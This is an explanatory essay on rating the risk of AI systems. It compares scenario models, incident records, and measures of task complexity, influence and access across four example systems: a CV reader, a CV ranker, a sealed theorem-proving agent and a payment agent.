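Measures of a model's compute or abilities give the same result for every use of that model. A company could run a spelling tutor and a debt-collection tool on the same model, and both would score the same. Thresholds based on these measures make sense for deciding what a developer must do before release, but not for deciding whether a particular employer's hiring software needs checking.

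### Scenarios and incident records

A risk model, as Touzet and colleagues use the term, is meant to estimate harm directly. The analyst writes out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then assigns a likelihood to each step and a severity to each outcome. Nuclear engineers and insurers have done this for decades.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices, and criminals send it 300 fake invoices a year. The agent fails to recognise 4% of them, or 12. A separate program compares the bank details with the supplier's file and misses a quarter of those 12, so three fake invoices get paid. At an average of €4,000 each, the expected loss is €12,000 a year.

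The second check may be less reliable on the invoices that fool the agent, because these may come from the most skilled criminals, who have also tampered with the supplier's file. If the check misses three quarters of these invoices instead of one quarter, the estimated loss triples to €36,000. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this kind of dependency. They also find that existing scenarios usually cover only one kind of danger, and often only part of the path from hazard to harm.

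Unlike a rating of "medium-high", even a rough scenario shows where a safeguard would do the most good. Here, protecting the supplier file might help more than buying a better model.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. They consider such guarantees difficult for current AI because nobody designs a model's inner workings by hand. But a guarantee can sometimes come from outside the model, as with the bank's limit of €5,000 a day. The limit gives staff time to notice mistakes before the losses become large, although it doesn't make mistakes less frequent.

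Scenario models follow risk most closely in principle, but they do badly on the other tests. They take a lot of work, and two teams may imagine different scenarios and guess different probabilities. A company that wants a low figure can get one by making several small optimistic assumptions, none of which looks dishonest alone. Touzet and colleagues describe a process that might reduce this problem: developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. That could be worth the effort for a few very powerful models, but hardly for all routine software, such as programs that read invoices.

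Incident records replace some guesses about risk with facts. Their main limitation is that they come after the harm, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has run n times without an incident, and the runs are independent, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 3,000 payments without fraud, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 frauds a year for a system that makes a million payments a year.

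A record of how often a system fails also reveals little about how severe a failure can be, as when a single flight plan stopped NATS's software. Public collections of AI incidents count the harms that journalists and users notice but not how often people use each system, so a widely used product with a low error rate can easily have more entries than a product with a high error rate that few people use. These collections may also omit errors that victims can't see, such as a wrong place in a ranking.

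### Four systems compared

The measures can give very different answers about the same systems. Consider four:

- A CV reader copies details from job applications into a table.
- A CV ranker scores the applicants for a vacancy and sorts them.
- A theorem agent looks for proofs of unsolved mathematical problems on a computer with no outside connection, and a separate program checks each proof.
- A payment agent compares suppliers' invoices with orders and pays those that match.

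The influence and consequence ratings below use Kandikatla and Radeljić's table. The consequence is high for both CV systems because the decision is who gets a job. The FDA recommends judging consequence by the decision itself, regardless of how the model contributes to it.

| System | Task complexity | Influence and consequence | Access and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Low | Medium if recruiters also read the CVs, high if they see only the table | Low risk: it fills in a table and the CVs still exist |
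| CV ranker | High if the task includes scoring, low if it is only sorting | High | Low risk: it changes only a list |
| Theorem agent | Very high | Low | Low risk while the computer stays sealed |
| Payment agent | Low | High, or medium-high with a small spending limit | High risk: it can send money that may not come back |

The theorem agent ranks first by a wide margin on complexity, but it is the least dangerous of the four by the other two measures. A failed proof wastes only computing time. The checker has to accept a proof before anyone believes it, so the agent itself has little influence. Its risk rating would rise if a bank planned to protect its customers' data with a method that relied on the proof, because a wrong decision would then have serious consequences. The rating would also rise if someone connected the computer to the internet, since an agent that can solve very hard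 problems might find many uses for a connection.

The payment agent does clerical work that a new employee could learn in a morning, but it rates high because it acts on its own conclusions, and the money may be impossible to recover by the time anyone disagrees with them.

The CV ranker exposes a weakness in the third measure, access. It can't delete, send or buy anything, and a recruiter can restore the original list with one click, so an assessor who looks only at permissions would consider it harmless. But once the employer has hired someone else, the applicant who was wrongly placed 200th can't get the job. Access works well for systems that act, but it understates the risk of systems that advise. An assessor who also asked whether people can reverse the resulting decision would give the ranker a much higher risk rating.

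The CV reader is the hardest to rate because its influence depends entirely on how the employer uses its table, and the provider may sell the same program to employers who use it differently. A qualification missing from the table does little damage if recruiters open every application. But if they filter the table by qualification and reject the rest, the omission effectively determines the outcome for anyone whose degree the program missed.

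An assessor who considered a missed job less serious than a missed diagnosis could reasonably rate the consequence as medium, which would lower both CV systems by one level and leave the payment agent and the theorem agent unchanged. The four systems were also chosen to make the measures disagree, so they can't show how often the measures disagree in practice. Someone would have to rate a random sample of real systems by all three measures to find that out. Anthropic's classification of tool calls by both complexity and risk suggests that this is feasible, at least for agents.

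### Where complexity still adds information

The complexity of a task is very useful for deciding how to test a system, and none of the better measures helps with that. A program that approves or rejects a form based on ten yes-or-no answers has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs. A tester can try all of them in seconds and prove that the program makes no mistakes. With 40 such answers there are about a trillion combinations, so the tester has to rely on a sample, and if the form accepts free text, there is no complete list of inputs to sample from.

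Wang and colleagues also point out that when a system does one defined task, evaluators know what counts as a correct answer, can choose test cases that cover the intended use, and can repeat one another's results. Evaluators lose all three advantages with a general-purpose model. The CV reader may be as dangerous as the CV ranker in some offices, but it is much easier to test, because anyone can compare its table with the original CVs, whereas there is no answer key for who deserves an interview.

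This gives a regulator a reason to treat a simple task differently without exempting it. If a simple system has serious consequences, the regulator could ask for a measured error rate, which the provider can easily supply. For a complex system with similar consequences, a single error rate might mean little, and the regulator might need trial runs, expert review and monitoring after release. The FDA's approach allows this, because its rating determines how much evidence a company needs, while the details of the model and its use determine what kind.

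Complexity also helps in planning human supervision. A person can realistically approve each action in a three-step task, but not in a 300-step one. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead focus on whether someone is in a position to notice trouble and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data are consistent with it. Complexity also predicts when an agent will need help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that the agent may not always stop at the right moments.

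Afroogh and colleagues place tasks on a grid with risk on one axis and complexity on the other. They use risk to decide how closely people should supervise the AI, and complexity to decide what the AI should do. Brainstorming is complex but low-risk, so a person and an AI can work on it together. For tasks that are both complex and high-risk, they recommend that a person lead and the AI look for flaws in the person's reasoning. For a simple, high-risk task such as dispensing medication, an AI can do much of the routine work, but they want strict human oversight and a separate check on the result because errors, though rare, can kill a patient.
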